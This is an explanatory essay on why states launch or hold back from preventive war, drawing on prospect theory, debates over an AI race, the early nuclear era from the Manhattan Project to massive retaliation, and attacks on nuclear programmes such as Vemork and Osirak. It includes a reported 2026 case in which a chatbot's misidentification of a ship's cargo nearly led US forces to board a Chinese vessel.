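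These choices are imaginary, but the results have held up well. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated the original prospect theory experiments with 4,098 people in 19 countries and found mostly the same patterns, though often weaker. Politicians seem susceptible too. Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) tested serving legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found that how a choice was described strongly affected the risks they would take.

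Political scientists have used prospect theory to explain why leaders take large risks when their position is getting worse. Rose McDermott's *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998) applies it to Jimmy Carter's attempt in April 1980 to rescue American hostages in Tehran by helicopter. Carter was losing support at home and prestige abroad, and McDermott argues that he accepted a dangerous plan because it offered a chance to recover his losses all at once. The mission failed and eight servicemen died.

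The leaders of a declining power could reason in the same way, treating a rival's new technology as a certain loss and war as a gamble that might prevent it. But when nobody knows whether the technology will work, they may see the losses from war as certain and waiting as the gamble, since the rival's project may fail and do them no harm. Prospect theory can therefore predict either war or patience, depending on which loss seems certain to the leaders. Historians rarely have enough evidence to establish which one did without inferring it from what the leaders then chose.

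People also tend to give small probabilities too much weight. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates imply that people treat a 1 percent chance of a loss roughly like a 4 percent chance. Governments can go much further. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said after the September 2001 attacks that if there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. A government that applied this rule to every new technology would find reasons to attack almost everywhere.

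### The danger of being sure

Some scholars think certainty causes more trouble than doubt. Mitzen and Schweller (2011), in *Knowing the unknown unknowns*, describe "misplaced certainty", in which leaders are confident without good grounds that they know a rival's strength or intentions, and stay confident even when the evidence turns against them. A government that is unsure about a rival may try to learn more by talking or asking for inspections, but one that is sure the rival is hostile will probably treat any friendly gesture as a trick.

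The invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits this description well. Inspectors had been out of the country for four years, and American officials could have said that they didn't know the state of its weapons programmes. Many instead said they were sure that the weapons existed, and when the inspectors returned and found none, they took this as evidence that Iraq was hiding them. Debs and Monteiro explain the war by uncertainty about hidden investment. Both explanations can be right if American leaders began with a reasonable suspicion and then came to treat it as fact.

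*The Rubicon Theory of War* (Johnson and Tierney 2011) argues that people compare their options fairly carefully before making a decision. Once they turn to carrying it out, they become less open to new information and more confident that they are in control. In a crisis, leaders who have come to believe that war is inevitable may therefore consider fewer compromises, approve more ambitious plans, and give less weight to intelligence that would have changed their minds earlier.

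Schub's *Are You Certain?* argues that certainty makes peace more likely when the available information justifies it, as bargaining theory predicts. But leaders and their advisers often exaggerate how precise their information is, which can make war more likely. Schub expects this error to be most common when a government leaves its diplomats out of the assessment and when its leader has no combat experience. This suggests that a government would be unwise to rely only on a small, secret group of weapons specialists to assess a foreign programme to develop a new technology.

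Leaders have practical reasons to sound sure, because people are reluctant to follow someone who seems hesitant. An essay in War on the Rocks accepts this but argues that leaders are still more likely to see too little uncertainty than too much. Patrick Porter's *Taking Uncertainty Seriously* similarly criticizes Western governments for describing the world as dangerously unpredictable while remaining confident that they can foresee and prevent threats. Porter recommends using power more conservatively and preparing for predictions to fail.

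A CNN article from September 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), describes an example involving AI. An intelligence report circulated through the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship.

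An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's cargo, and then used AI to turn the findings into a report. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), which summarizes CNN's account, says that aircraft were already in the air and troops were getting ready to board when a closer review showed that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

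The account rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom said that the false report "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Feng's article in the Global Times, a state newspaper, presents the reaction of Chinese analysts, not of the government. Shen Yi of Fudan University called for joint measures to keep technical failures from turning into security crises, and said these would not require either country to share its algorithms or military models.

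Boarding the ship might not have led to war. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and American forces followed it for weeks. The two governments eventually agreed to have it inspected in a Saudi port, and the inspectors found no such chemicals. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. The affair also shows that intelligence agencies made this kind of mistake long before modern chatbots existed.

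Still, the chatbot may have made the mistake of 2026 harder to notice. Intercepts about a ship's manifest can be fragmentary, and an analyst working through them by hand would probably have noticed the gaps. A fluent report can hide those gaps from the officers who read it. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) points out that a person was directly supervising the AI. That person did not catch the error, and the operation stopped only because other officials rechecked the claim. They might have had less time to recheck it if the ship had been about to reach port.

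### Would faster progress be safer?

Kreps argues that the security dilemma gets worse when states can't judge each other's capabilities. She therefore expects the greatest danger in the period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, which she thinks could last 15 to 30 years. A faster race would shorten that period, but governments would also need to be able to follow the race through published test results and data on the scale of computing and energy use.

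Kreps also thinks that AGI itself could help keep the peace. It could simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate and warn leaders about consequences they had missed. Rival governments would run their own systems but could agree on common formats and ways of testing them. Kreps thinks the kind of sameness people often complain about in AI-assisted writing would be useful in a crisis, because governments with similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other.

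Miles Brundage argues nearly the opposite in the same collection. He considers speed itself dangerous because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety. When he wrote in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies saying they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside experts often had only days or weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months.

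Brundage fears two kinds of war in particular. The first is a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to each other too quickly for people to intervene, much as trading programs helped cause the stock market's sudden crash in May 2010. The second is a preventive war (Brundage calls it pre-emptive), started to stop a rival from gaining an intolerable advantage. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop ideas about deterrence and start talking to each other, yet Washington and Moscow set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. Brundage warns that with AI, the balance of power could change within weeks or months.

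The dispute depends partly on what governments would learn if progress were more visible. Published test scores would show how far a rival had got, but not its intentions, and perhaps not what the technology could do in a war. Better information could also prompt an attack. In the table above, a government waits if it gives its rival's weapon a 10 percent chance of working, but attacks if it has proof that the weapon will work. Visibility is reassuring mainly when two rivals are close in progress or when the one behind has little to fear.

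Kreps cites the nuclear crises of 1945 to 1962 as evidence that uncertainty is dangerous, but the last of them came after uncertainty had decreased. In 1961 American satellites showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than Washington had feared, and American officials said so in public. The next year Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba. Many historians think he did so partly to make up for this weakness, which was now public.

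Visibility would also be hard to achieve during a race. Kreps acknowledges that a state that revealed its progress while its rival hid its own could be at a disadvantage, and that authoritarian governments might prefer secrecy. Brundage expects outsiders to be able to estimate how much computing power a country has. They would find it harder to tell who controls a particular data centre, what it is doing, or how efficient its software is. The collection's editors suggest that the argument may depend on whether competition itself makes governments less willing to be open.

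The Chinese ship example shows the risk of relying on AI to clear up misunderstandings. Kreps accepts that AI systems could still invent facts and that a small error might grow as it passed through a chain of decisions. She recommends that militaries test the systems early and agree on what to do when they fail. If both governments used systems that made the same mistake, having similar forecasts would provide little protection.

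Most of Kreps's reasons support openness much more strongly than speed. Governments could publish test results and track computing power without speeding up AI development, which would reduce misunderstandings and leave more time to correct errors. The case for speed is stronger if the period of uncertainty would otherwise last for decades. If AI progresses as quickly as Brundage forecasts, that period will be short anyway, and a faster race would shorten it only slightly.

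## How did governments first respond to the atomic bomb?

The United States set out to build an atomic bomb because it feared that Germany was already building one. Over the next fifteen years, American leaders tried or considered most of the possible responses to a dangerous technology, including a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. They left unusually full records of their reasons.

| Date | Response | Main events |
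|---|---|---|
| 1939–41 | Study the problem | Roosevelt sets up a small uranium committee; American physicists stop publishing on fission |
| 1942–45 | Race, keep secrets, control uranium | The Manhattan Project; Britain and the United States buy up ore |
| August 1945 | Use the bomb | Hiroshima and Nagasaki; Stalin orders a crash programme |
| 1946 | Negotiate | The Acheson-Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan |
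| 1945–50 | Debate an attack | Some officers and scientists argue for preventive war; Truman rejects it |
| 1950 | Race again | Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb, then a general rearmament |
| 1953–54 | Deter | Eisenhower bases defence on nuclear retaliation and formally rules out preventive war |

### A race against Germany

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Physicists in several countries soon realised that a chain of these splits might cause an enormous explosion. Refugees from Hitler were the most worried, because they knew how good German physics was. One of them, Leo Szilard, drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. The two men warned that a bomb might be possible, noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines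 it had seized, and urged Roosevelt to secure ore from the Belgian Congo.

Roosevelt set up a committee, and its first grant for experiments was $6,000. Nobody yet knew whether a bomb would fit in an aircraft, and for two years the American government mostly watched and studied.

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, England, estimated that a bomb would need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, rather than the tons others had assumed. The true figure was much higher than a kilogram, but still low enough for an aircraft to carry the bomb. Frisch and Peierls also worked out the basic idea of nuclear deterrence, five years before the bomb existed. They reasoned that no shelter could protect a city, and that the best defence against a German bomb would be a British one with which to threaten retaliation.

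Roosevelt approved a much larger effort in October 1941, and the army took charge the next year. The Manhattan Project eventually cost about $2 billion and employed more than 120,000 people. Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* explains that fear of a German bomb drove both the British and the American projects. But Germany decided in 1942, the same year the army took charge of the American project, not to make a serious effort, and the Americans did not find out until late 1944. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, then resigned. Almost all his colleagues stayed, many hoping that the bomb would end the war with Japan.

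Secrecy about fission began before the crash programme to build a bomb. In 1940 American physicists agreed to stop publishing their work on fission. Two years later a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that the leading American physicists no longer appeared in the journals. He wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

Britain and the United States tried to keep uranium from everyone else. In 1944 they set up a joint trust to buy ore, mainly from the Congo. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, believed that a shortage of good ore might delay a Soviet bomb by up to twenty years. But Soviet geologists found enough poorer ore at home and in eastern Europe. The Allies also used force, most famously in the raids on a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for German reactors. In March 1945 Groves had American bombers destroy a uranium works at Oranienburg,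 near Berlin, chiefly to keep it from the Soviet Union, which was still an ally.

### Hiroshima and the Soviet crash programme

Germany had surrendered by the time the first two bombs were ready, and President Harry Truman used them on Japan. Holloway concludes that Truman's main aim was to force Japan to surrender, and that a secondary aim was to strengthen his position against Stalin. Stalin saw the bombing as a move against the Soviet Union.

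Spies had kept Stalin informed about the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet effort stayed small while the country was fighting for survival. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that turned it into a crash programme under Lavrentiy Beria, his security chief. "Build the bomb—it will remove the great danger from us," he told his scientists, according to Avey's *Tempting Fate* (2019).

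Stalin also became harder to bargain with. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London that September, the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, reportedly told his Soviet counterpart that if the stalling went on he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket. In *Atomic Cowboys*, Battle (2026) considers such talk typical of the Truman administration at the time. The Americans hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union more accommodating, but Stalin feared that any concession would invite more pressure, and he ordered his diplomats to show "tenacity and steadfastness". Holloway judges that the bomb made Soviet leaders more careful about war and less willing to compromise.

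### The offer of international control

Henry Stimson, the retiring secretary of war, had foreseen this reaction. In September 1945 he urged Truman to approach Moscow directly about sharing control of atomic energy, because negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would increase Soviet suspicion. Truman chose to work through the new United Nations, which set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946.

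Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked a panel to prepare an American proposal. It was led by David Lilienthal, the head of a government electricity and dam-building agency, and Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, supplied many of its ideas. The panel started from the dual-use problem. Inspectors who find a reactor can't tell what its owner plans to do with the plutonium, so a treaty that allowed national reactors and relied on inspection would probably fail.

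The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the State Department published in March 1946, proposed an international authority that would own or control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Countries could still use small amounts of material for research and medicine. An inspector who found a secret mine or reactor would no longer have to guess at the country's motives, because no country could lawfully have one. The report proposed no formal punishment for violations, but the authority would spread its plants around the world. If one country seized those on its soil, the others would have plants of their own and perhaps a year's warning before the first new bombs were ready.

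Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. Baruch kept most of it but insisted on two additions when he spoke to the commission on 14 June: violators would face swift and certain punishment, and no country could use its UN Security Council veto to escape it. Acheson thought these additions were a mistake because other countries could stop a great power that broke the agreement only by going to war, whatever the voting rules were, and the demand would give Moscow an easy reason to refuse. In both versions, the United States would give up its bombs only in stages, after the authority had begun to work.

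Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later. He proposed that countries first ban atomic bombs and destroy all existing ones within three months, and he refused to give up the veto. The dispute over who should go first was a commitment problem of the kind Powell describes. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign surveyors and stop its own work, then trust the Americans to disarm later. Gromyko's would have required the United States to give up its only advantage and trust that no secret Soviet project existed.

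The history site Weapons and Warfare calls the American offer generous in the circumstances, but says that Moscow saw it as a way to obstruct the Soviet programme and let the Americans keep their bombs. The suspicion was reasonable, since the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific that July, during the talks, and in August Congress banned the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain. But Stalin was also determined to have his own bomb, so he would probably have refused the plan even without Baruch's additions. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote had no effect without Soviet agreement.

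### How Stalin behaved under the American monopoly

In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the western part of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. Stalin wanted to stop the Americans, British and French from creating a West German state. The United States had about 50 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. As Avey points out, a simple theory of deterrence predicts that Stalin would have waited for his own bomb before challenging the only country that had one.

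Stalin challenged the Western powers over Berlin in 1948, but carefully. Soviet troops spent that spring harassing traffic to the city to see how the Americans would react. When the Soviet Union then blockaded West Berlin and the Western powers began to supply it by air, Soviet forces didn't shoot down their aircraft or jam their radar, and Soviet officials kept helping to manage the air routes. The Soviets also let a good deal of food and coal reach West Berlin from the surrounding zone. Their forces in Germany heavily outnumbered the Western troops there but made no preparations to attack westwards. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without having stopped the creation of West Germany.

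Avey argues that a country without nuclear weapons tries to keep a dispute too small to be worth a nuclear strike. This is harder for a country with a powerful army, because its enemy has more to fear from it. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe, so Stalin had to limit himself more strictly than the leader of a country with a weaker army would have.

Stalin said publicly that atomic bombs could frighten only people with weak nerves, but he worried privately that a few of them could destroy Moscow. Six days after the Berlin blockade began, his government approved new air defences for the city. Avey admits that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders discussed an American nuclear attack when making decisions about Berlin. Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war, since the last one had devastated his country. The bombers that Truman sent to Britain during the crisis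 probably made little difference, because they could not carry atomic bombs and Soviet intelligence probably knew it.

### The first calls for an attack

The American monopoly did not stop Stalin from building a bomb, and some Americans wanted to stop him by force. In January 1946 Groves wrote that if the United States were "ruthlessly realistic", it would destroy the capacity of any country not firmly allied with it to make atomic weapons.

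The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later became a leader of the movement for nuclear disarmament, argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. He thought Stalin would probably give in, but he was willing to fight if the threat failed. Russell afterwards denied having held this view, then admitted it in a 1959 BBC interview. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped to design the bomb and was a founder of game theory, went further. According to his 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine, he said in 1950 that if people proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

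Preventive war had its strongest support among air force officers. Gentile (2000) explains in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* that they believed no defence could stop every bomber, so the best protection was to destroy an enemy's aircraft and factories first. In an official study of the air war against Japan, General Orvil Anderson argued that a country commits an act of war simply by building forces meant to destroy another, a definition under which bombing the Soviet Union would be self-defence.

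A board that had studied the Bikini tests recommended that the United States revise its idea of aggression and be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The proposal reached the White House in December 1947. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, bracketed these paragraphs to draw Truman's attention. The board was mainly worried about a surprise attack, though Gentile treats the episode as part of the planning for preventive war. The board's wording covered both pre-emptive and preventive strikes, and many officers at the time did not distinguish between them.

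### The hydrogen bomb

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, several years earlier than the Central Intelligence Agency had thought likely. The American government then had to decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off a far larger one.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to start a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The eight who met in October 1949, including their chairman, Oppenheimer, all opposed it. Six wrote that the United States should never build such a weapon, since it could hardly be used except to destroy large cities. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They argued that nobody could develop the bomb without a test, and that other countries would detect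 one. Meanwhile, they said, the United States could rely on its ordinary atomic bombs.

Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked on the idea of a hydrogen bomb since 1942, wanted to go ahead with it, as did the Joint Chiefs. They thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. On 31 January 1950, Truman met his advisers for about seven minutes and asked whether the Russians could build it. When the advisers said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice.

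Truman chose to race for the hydrogen bomb without knowing whether it would work. Los Alamos did not find a usable design until 1951. Racing requires much less certainty than attacking, because a government can cancel a research programme that fails. But once each side assumes the worst about the other, neither is likely to cancel its programme. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or stupidity.

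The United States exploded a ten-megaton device several hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate design nine months later and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955.

### Truman and Eisenhower reject preventive war

Truman had also ordered a review of American strategy. Paul Nitze, a State Department official, led the drafting of the resulting paper, NSC-68, between February and April 1950. According to the chapter on NSC-68 in *America's Cold Warrior*, he had come to think the chance of war was "considerably greater" than it had been the previous autumn. NSC-68 predicted that by 1954 or 1955 Soviet forces could devastate the United States in a surprise nuclear attack.

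They nonetheless rejected preventive war. They argued that an atomic attack probably wouldn't make the Soviet government surrender, and that the Soviet army could respond by occupying most of Europe. They also argued that many Americans would think such a war wrong, and that even a victory would leave a world that was very hard to govern. The team did accept pre-emption, and wanted the United States to be able to strike first if a Soviet attack was clearly on its way.

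NSC-68 called for rapid rearmament, but Truman was not persuaded at first. In May 1950 he sent Congress the smallest defence budget since the war and asked for further cuts. Ojserkis shows in *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race* that Truman changed course only after North Korea invaded South Korea in June. The invasion made American officials more worried about what Stalin might do with his large army in Europe.

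The Korean War also brought the argument about preventive war into the open. Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in a speech in Boston on 25 August that the United States should be willing to do anything for peace, even "instituting a war to compel cooperation". The State Department disowned the speech the next day. A week later a newspaper reported that Anderson, by then head of the Air War College, had said he could destroy the Soviet Union's five "A-bomb nests" in a week if ordered to. The air force chief suspended him. Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators in a radio address on 1 September.

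Bernard Brodie, a political scientist who had been among the first to write about nuclear deterrence, sent Anderson a sympathetic letter the next day. Gentile takes the letter as a sign that Brodie understood the logic of Anderson's position, whether or not he accepted it.

Dwight Eisenhower had also spoken against preventive war that year. In remarks quoted in the newsletter post *Project Solarium III*, he said there was "no such thing", because war creates the conditions for more war. But he returned to the question as president. On 8 September 1953, less than a month after the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device, he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the cost of staying permanently ready to retaliate. He feared that if the contest went on indefinitely, this cost would push the United States into war or dictatorship. In that case, Americans would have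 to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate".

Historians disagree about how seriously to take this passage. Eisenhower may have been considering an attack, or he may have been showing Dulles where an endless and expensive arms race would lead. The second reading fits what he did next. In October 1953 he approved a policy, NSC 162/2, that was meant to be affordable for decades. He told a press conference in 1954 that there were "all sorts of reasons, moral and political and everything else" against preventive war. That year he also rejected a proposal from a Joint Chiefs study group that the United States consider deliberately provoking a war before the Soviet hydrogen bomb was ready for use. Early in January 1955 he approved a December policy paper in which his advisers wrote that the United States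 and its allies must reject preventive war and any act meant to provoke war.

### Why did the United States hold back?

While only the United States had the bomb, its forces could not have done what the advocates of an attack wanted. Avey puts the American stockpile at 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948, only about two or three dozen bombers could carry them, and a team of 39 people needed almost two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack in which no crew hit its target and the typical miss was nearly two miles.

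According to Battle, the air force also had a list of some 4,000 industrial targets in the Soviet Union, but its crews could not have found many of them. Its analysts relied heavily on interviews with former soldiers who had fought there, and the United States had no agents inside the country before 1949. In a war plan of late 1947, code-named Broiler, the planners wanted to drop 34 bombs on 24 cities and assumed that at least 100 would be available. Because atomic secrets were so closely held, few of the planners knew that the true stock was far smaller. Some crews would also have had too little fuel to return.

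In May 1949 a committee of officers estimated the effect of a successful atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. They concluded that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not defeat the country, and might make its people more willing to fight.

Meanwhile the Soviet army could have taken revenge on western Europe. British officials estimated in 1949 that the Western allies could muster only about ten divisions there, against more than thirty Soviet divisions in eastern Europe and well over a hundred in the Soviet Union itself. American intelligence thought the Soviet army could overrun the continent in about six months, and some officers expected it to take only two. Some historians think these estimates exaggerated Soviet strength. Avey and Ojserkis both accept that they did to some extent, but think the Soviet advantage was real. In terms of the earlier model,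 war would have been very damaging for the United States even though Soviet bombers could not yet reach it.

These military obstacles are enough to explain why Truman did not attack before 1949, but not why Eisenhower decided against attacking in 1954, when the United States had well over a thousand bombs, more than enough bombers to deliver them, and a large lead over the Soviet Union. By then, though, Soviet atomic bombs could destroy London or Paris and might have reached a few American cities. Eisenhower also doubted that victory would be worth having. In June 1954 he asked a group of officers what the civilized world would do with a ruined and starving region stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

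Moral objections probably mattered too, though it is hard to say how much. Truman and Eisenhower both condemned preventive war in public, and some political scientists argue that moral objections keep democracies from starting one. Silverstone (2003), in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?*, tests this claim against the American debate over Iraq. He finds moral reluctance, but mostly among liberals, and 77 percent of senators voted to authorise that war. These objections can evidently give way when people are frightened enough. Moral arguments could also support an attack, as when Eisenhower wrote in his memorandum of a duty to future generations.

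The remaining explanation is that American leaders thought waiting would favor them. George Kennan, the diplomat who devised the policy of containment, argued in 1947 that Soviet power would weaken from within if the West kept it from expanding. Before August 1949, most officials expected the monopoly to last for years, so they saw no need to hurry.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg challenges this explanation in "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988–89). The title refers to the American nuclear lead, which would lose its value as the Soviet arsenal grew. Trachtenberg shows that worry about this decline was widespread between 1949 and 1954, and that many more officials took preventive war seriously than historians had realised. He doesn't claim that either president decided to start one, but he argues that the changing balance affected policy in less obvious ways. The Truman administration avoided widening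 the Korean War in 1950 and 1951, when it felt unready to fight the Soviet Union, and American policy became bolder once rearmament had restored confidence.

In *Waging Peace* (1998), Robert Bowie, who headed the State Department's planning staff under Eisenhower, and the historian Richard Immerman dispute how open the question of preventive war was, arguing that Eisenhower had ruled it out from the beginning. The policy of October 1953 partly supports them. Holloway notes that its drafters dropped the idea of a coming year of maximum danger and expected a stalemate in which neither side would want to start a war.

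Trachtenberg has stronger evidence of what officials feared than of what the two presidents were ready to do. Both presidents heard the argument for attacking while the United States was ahead, as theories of preventive war predict. They rejected it under quite different military conditions, so no single obstacle explains both decisions.

### From an idea to a doctrine

In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), Brodie wrote that the chief purpose of the armed forces had so far been to win wars, and that from now on it "must be to avert them". He argued that the United States first had to make sure it could retaliate after an atomic attack.

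American war planners did not adopt the idea of deterrence at once. Gentile argues that between 1945 and 1950 they treated the atomic bomb as a more powerful version of Second World War bombs and planned to win with it. He accuses Truman and later writers of reading deterrence back into those years. But the idea was certainly known at the time. In July 1948 Stuart Symington, the secretary of the air force, said that only the fear of atomic retaliation kept the Soviet Union from attacking. He was asking for more bombers at the time, and deterrence was a good argument for them.

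Cost was a major reason governments came to rely on the threat of nuclear retaliation. The American defence budget tripled between 1950 and 1953. In 1952 the heads of the British armed forces proposed relying mainly on this threat because it was cheaper than a large army. Eisenhower came to the same conclusion. Under NSC 162/2 the United States would treat nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions", and in January 1954 Dulles announced that the country would depend on its capacity to retaliate at places of its own choosing. Journalists called this policy "massive retaliation".

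Critics soon asked whether anyone would believe the threat of massive retaliation. If Soviet allies seized a small territory in Asia, the president would have to start a nuclear war or do nothing. *Observations on Massive Retaliation*, a critique reprinted by Teaching American History, argues that the policy belonged to the 1940s, when only one side could wage atomic war. As the Soviet arsenal grew, the United States would also lose cities if it carried out the threat.

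In the early 1950s Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician at RAND, and his colleagues studied the foreign airfields that American bombers would use in a war. They found that a small surprise attack could destroy many of the aircraft on the ground. A large number of bombs was therefore not enough to deter an enemy, because an enemy that could destroy them first would have a reason to try. Wohlstetter's work made second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, a central requirement of deterrence. Planners moved bombers back to the United States, and the government later put missiles in submarines and underground silos.

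By the mid-1950s, each side's leaders also knew that the other feared nuclear war. At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, Eisenhower told the Soviet leaders over dinner that a country using modern weapons risked destroying itself, and that winds could carry the effects across the northern hemisphere. Nikita Khrushchev recalled going home encouraged, because his enemies seemed to fear the Soviet Union as much as it feared them. Holloway believes this shared knowledge helped restrain both governments when their war plans still gave them strong reasons to strike first.

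American practice never fully matched the theory of deterrence. In *Rethinking the Bomb*, the historian Francis Gavin points out that the United States kept seeking nuclear superiority and planned to use nuclear weapons first if necessary. A country that wants them only to deter an attack needs just enough weapons to retaliate after a first strike. The American stockpile grew from 369 weapons in 1950 to more than 27,000 in 1962.

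## How often have states attacked a nuclear programme, and did it work?

Truman and Eisenhower never bombed the Soviet nuclear programme, but several governments have bombed the programmes of weaker countries. After Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps tried to collect every such case. They studied when states attack, or seriously consider attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country that does not yet have nuclear weapons. Their paper, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), covers 1941 to 2000.

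### Counting the attacks

*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) defines an attack as any strike on a nuclear facility, even one during a war that began for other reasons. Its dataset also includes all known cases in which a government seriously considered an attack but decided against it. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941, and about ten pairs of countries in which one considered attacking the other's programme but never did.

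Whether a state seriously considered an attack is partly a matter of judgement. Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and called it off at the last minute, which clearly counts, but a general's remark at a meeting is harder to classify.

Preventive attacks were less common than the total number of attacks suggests. Iraq's repeated bombing of an unfinished power station at Bushehr, in Iran, in the 1980s, for example, was part of a campaign against the Iranian economy. By 2012 Israel had carried out the only two peacetime attacks. About thirty countries have at least explored building nuclear weapons since 1939, and most of them were never attacked.

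Fuhrmann and Kreps find that a state is more likely to attack another's nuclear programme, or to consider attacking it, if the two have fought before, if their foreign policies clash, and if the target is highly autocratic. Each of these makes the prospect of the target getting a bomb more frightening. Israel never raided Algeria's reactors, even though Algeria may have wanted nuclear weapons and the two countries were on poor terms. Fuhrmann thinks this was partly because they had never fought a major war.

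In Fuhrmann and Kreps's main analysis, past violence has an estimated effect of 2.845, with a standard error (a measure of its imprecision) of 1.006. If past violence made no difference, chance alone would produce a result this strong about once in 200 tries. Fox and colleagues got the same figures in 2020 when they reran the analysis with the original data and code. This rules out a slip in the calculation, but choosing the cases differently might give a different result.

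More surprisingly, the study finds that neither the prospect of retaliation nor the fear of international condemnation deters attackers. Individual cases seem to contradict this. Fuhrmann writes in his own chapter that the United States left Chinese and North Korean sites alone partly because an attack might have led to a much larger war, and that Indian officials feared condemnation if they bombed Kahuta. One possible reason is that the study groups attacks with serious plans to attack. A government that prepared a raid and then called it off is counted with one that went ahead, so the statistics may be better at showing why leaders consider attacking than why they decide against it.

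*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined whether 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007 worked. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because many bombs missed and the attackers often did not know where the important sites were. The attacks that caused a delay came well before the target was close to building a bomb, which is when an attacker has the weakest legal case because it can't claim to be stopping an imminent threat.

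### Raids on countries without a bomb

The first target was the heavy-water plant at Vemork, in German-occupied Norway. In November 1942 British commandos set out to destroy it, but their gliders crashed. Norwegian saboteurs blew up the equipment the following February, but the Germans repaired it within months. American bombers hit the plant in November 1943. When the Germans tried to move the remaining heavy water to Germany by ferry in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry, killing Norwegian passengers as well as Germans.

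The Allies were right that Vemork was a bottleneck, but they did not know that Germany had already decided against a serious effort to build a bomb. The raids set back a research reactor that was very unlikely to affect the war.

Israel made a similar mistake about Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad. France had supplied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, inspected it. Iranian aircraft damaged it slightly in September 1980, soon after Iraq invaded Iran. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed it, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and used them against Israel. Begin wanted to attack before the reactor started running, because bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

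Saddam wanted the option of a bomb, but the Osirak reactor was not going to supply the plutonium for one. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who has studied the Iraqi programme, explains in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) that Iraq meant to use Osirak to gain experience for a later reactor that international inspectors would not monitor. After the raid, Iraq made a much more determined effort to get a bomb. It turned to enriching uranium in secret, and by the Gulf War in 1991 it was close to being able to build one.

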